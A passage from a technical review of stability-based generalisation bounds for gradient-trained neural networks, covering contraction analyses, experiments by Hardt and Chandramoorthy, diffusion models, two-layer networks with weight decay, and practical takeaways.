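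As with Fabiani's matrices, no such metric works everywhere for a loss with two separate minima. Kozachkov and colleagues therefore treat runs that start close to one minimum and stay in a contracting region around it. These runs have stability of order 1/n without any noise or barrier crossing. For a connected valley of minima, where distances between runs do not grow but may not shrink, their bound increases in proportion to the training time. They report no measurements on networks. They tested 4,000 random metrics on a linear problem with three parameters, and the ordinary Euclidean metric gave the smallest bound, as they prove it does for kernel ridge regression.

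The published version, Kozachkov (2023), in *Generalization as Dynamical Robustness*, adds a result about a model's outputs. It relates their contraction to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient is at least proportional to the excess loss, and derives stability bounds for wide networks. A linear model with more parameters than examples shows why outputs are easier. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the vector p of predictions on the training inputs obeys

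dp/dt = −(1/n)XXᵀ(p − y),

where the rows of X are the inputs. If XXᵀ is invertible, predictions from any two starting points converge, although the parameters may never meet. Predictions on new inputs may still differ, because a starting difference orthogonal to the training inputs persists, but stability compares runs from the same starting point.

Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, compare average losses instead of parameters. They replace the final model's loss on an example z with the average loss on z over an infinitely long run, and assume that this average is the same for almost every starting point. Their stability constant is the most this average can change for any z when one training example changes. From it they derive a high-probability bound like Bousquet and Elisseeff's. The bound applies to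 the average risk over a run, and so to a checkpoint picked at random rather than the last one.

This allows runs to separate exponentially. Chandramoorthy and colleagues ran gradient descent from 100 starting points on one-dimensional losses with several minima. At small learning rates, different starts led to different minima. At larger rates, the motion became chaotic on the sharper losses, so nearby runs moved apart. The average rate of separation, however, was about the same from every start.

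They also bound the stability constant by a term of order 1/(n(1 − q)), where q is the mixing rate of a Markov chain on loss values. This chain is hard to sample because the actual sequence of losses is not Markov, so they suggest judging q from the fluctuations of the test loss. This can mislead, because the loss can be steady even when changing one training example shifts it by much more than 1/n. For example, full gradient descent on the loss θ⁴/4 − zθ, with 50,000 examples split evenly between z = 1 and z = −1, converges to 0. Flipping the sign of z in one example moves the limit to 0.034 and changes the loss on an example by about the same amount, which is roughly 1,700 times 1/n. But the loss does not fluctuate once gradient descent has converged.

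### What experiments have measured

Hardt and colleagues made the most direct measurements in their 2015 paper. They removed one random example from a training set, made a second version in which that example replaced another, and trained on both versions with the same random seed. Every 100 steps they recorded the normalised Euclidean distance between the two networks, layer by layer. They used small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the larger AlexNet on ImageNet, and a recurrent network with two layers of 200 units on a text corpus of 929,000 words. On CIFAR-10 they used constant learning rates and no weight decay, dropout or data augmentation, and test error fell below 20%.

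The distance grew more slowly than linearly in the number of steps t, even where the theory allows exponential growth, so the exponential bound is very loose for these networks. This does not show that the distance levels off, because √t and ln t also grow more slowly than t without levelling off. The CIFAR-10 runs also lasted at most 60 passes through the training data.

Two other findings suggest that the networks were not in the regime that contraction describes. Halving the learning rate η roughly halved the generalisation error, as expected from a bound proportional to ηt, whereas a late-time contraction bound barely depends on η. On ImageNet, the distance grew much faster when the changed example came at the very start of training than when it came later, but under contraction early differences would fade.

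Parameter distance and generalisation error also closely tracked each other. But both tend to increase during training, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem that one controls the other.

Chandramoorthy and colleagues trained the image classifiers VGG16 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, using momentum 0.9, a learning rate of 0.01 and minibatches of 128. In four runs of VGG16 from different initialisations, the second-layer weights followed separate paths, while the average test accuracies converged to similar values. The weights would separate even if the networks differed only by a permutation of their units. Their theory also assumes equal average loss on every example, which is a stronger condition than equal accuracy because two networks can have the same accuracy and misclassify different images.

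To estimate stability, they compared the average test loss of VGG16 over 1,200 passes on datasets that differ in one example, using 45 pairs of runs. They repeated this after randomising the labels with probability 0.1, 0.17, 0.25 or 0.5. Both their estimated lower bound on the stability constant and the test error increased with label noise. Because training is random, paired runs also differ for reasons unrelated to the changed example. The effect of one example may be of order 1/50,000, so pairs trained on identical data would be needed to separate it from this randomness.

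In ResNet18 experiments averaged over 10 initialisations, ranking the five noise levels by the autocorrelation of the test loss gave the same order as ranking them by the gap between training and test loss. The autocorrelation here is the autocovariance divided by the squared mean loss instead of the variance, so a high value can reflect large fluctuations as well as slow mixing.

More recent experiments concern diffusion models, which generate data by learning to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to the data, rather than to the network's parameters. In *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models*, Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues (2025) trained such models with Adam at various learning rates and minibatch sizes, on a synthetic Gaussian mixture, MNIST and a set of butterfly images. Both settings clearly affected sample quality on all three datasets.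 Further experiments included SGLD.

Dupuis and colleagues split the model's error into the training loss, a term that depends only on the data, and a generalisation gap of order 1/√n. The gap matters here because a model that perfectly fits its training objective reproduces the training images. They bound the gap using gradient norms or the geometry of the training path, so their experiments are relevant to algorithm-dependent bounds in general but do not measure contraction.

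### Two-layer networks with strong weight decay

Uniform-in-time control does exist for some actual networks. Guillin and colleagues study two-layer networks of width N with output ŷ(x) = (1/N) Σ σ(θⁱ, x), where θⁱ holds the weights of hidden unit i. One step of SGD is

θⁱ ← (1 − γλ)θⁱ + γ(y − ŷ(x))∇σ(θⁱ, x), with γ proportional to 1/N.

Suppose labels are at most A in size and σ is at most B in size, and that the gradient of σ in θⁱ has length at most G and is s-Lipschitz. If λ exceeds λ* = (A + B)s + G² and γ is small enough, every step brings two copies of the network closer, whichever example it uses. At any time, the prediction at a given input is then within order 1/√N of the infinite-width limit with high probability, and the constant in this bound does not grow with training time.

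This is not a generalisation bound, because each step uses a fresh example. But the contraction step also works for repeated examples, and a generalisation bound follows in a few lines. Let D be the mean distance between corresponding hidden units in two runs on neighbouring datasets that pick the same indices. For γλ ≤ 1,

E Dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − γ(λ − λ*)) E Dₜ + 2γ(A + B)G/n.

The predictions differ by at most GD and the squared losses by at most (A + B)GD, so at all times

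ε ≤ 2(A + B)²G²/(n(λ − λ*)).

For σ = tanh(w·x), with inputs of length at most 1 and labels between −1 and 1, λ* is about 2.54. With λ = 3 and n = 50,000, the bound is 0.00035. The bound holds without noise and does not depend on the width, the learning rate or the number of steps.

This contraction severely limits what the network can fit. The same calculation applies to two hidden units of a single network, since both are updated using the same example and the same error y − ŷ. Each step brings them closer together, so all the hidden units converge to the same weights and the network ends up equivalent to one unit. With two examples, x = ±1 with labels ±1, and λ = 3, its predictions level off at ±0.24. The penalty is just as dominant in the usual convention, where the weight decay would be λ/N, an ordinary value of 0.0003 for N = 10,000, because the loss gradient for each unit is also divided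 by N.

Training the output weights as well makes the gradients unbounded, which puts the network outside even the paper's extension to unbounded activations.

### Homogeneous networks

Ma and colleagues avoid strong weight decay and a global Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the weights by c > 0 multiplies both the network's output ŷ and their loss max(0, −yŷ) by c^H, so for H > 1 the loss is not Lipschitz over the whole weight space. They therefore measure the loss after rescaling the weights to length 1, and assume Lipschitz continuity and approximate smoothness only on the unit sphere. An extension based on on-average model stability removes even this Lipschitz condition.

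Their bound after T steps of SGD on n training examples is a constant times T^a/n, where the exponent a is below 1 and depends on the problem. With one example per step, 300 passes over 50,000 examples take 15 million steps, so T^a/n is below 1 only if a is below about 0.65.

The bounds also require noisy labels and a rescaled training loss that stays above half the lowest achievable population loss. This excludes networks that memorise the noisy labels. If the training loss were lower, the generalisation gap would be at least half the lowest achievable population loss, so no valid bound could tend to zero.

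### What practitioners can infer

None of these results justifies training indefinitely. At ordinary settings, the growing half of the contraction bound applies, and the measured generalisation error also depends on the learning rate and the length of training. Even if weight decay alone affected the distance between two runs, halving that distance would take about 177 passes through the data with η = 0.1 and λ = 10⁻⁴.

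The contraction bound doesn't help in choosing the weight decay either. Raising λ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ lowers the best possible exponent from about 5,000β to 500β, but the bound is still useless at β = 1. We can safely infer that weight decay limits how far any dataset can move the parameters. If it is strong enough to make every step contract, it also limits the influence of each example, but the two-layer case shows how much this can worsen the fit.

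At practical levels of added noise, the support comes from the divergence bounds and the experiments with them, because mixing between valleys of the loss would require far more noise. Results for added noise also do not carry over to minibatch noise, which can vanish where the model fits its data.

The theory gives no reason to prefer small minibatches, because the factor k/n in Farghly and Rebeschini's bound comes only from their proof. Minibatch size may still matter in practice, as it did for the diffusion models.

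A held-out test set gives a much stronger guarantee for a particular network. With 10,000 examples that played no part in training or selecting the model, the measured error rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true one with probability at least 95%, whatever the training algorithm.
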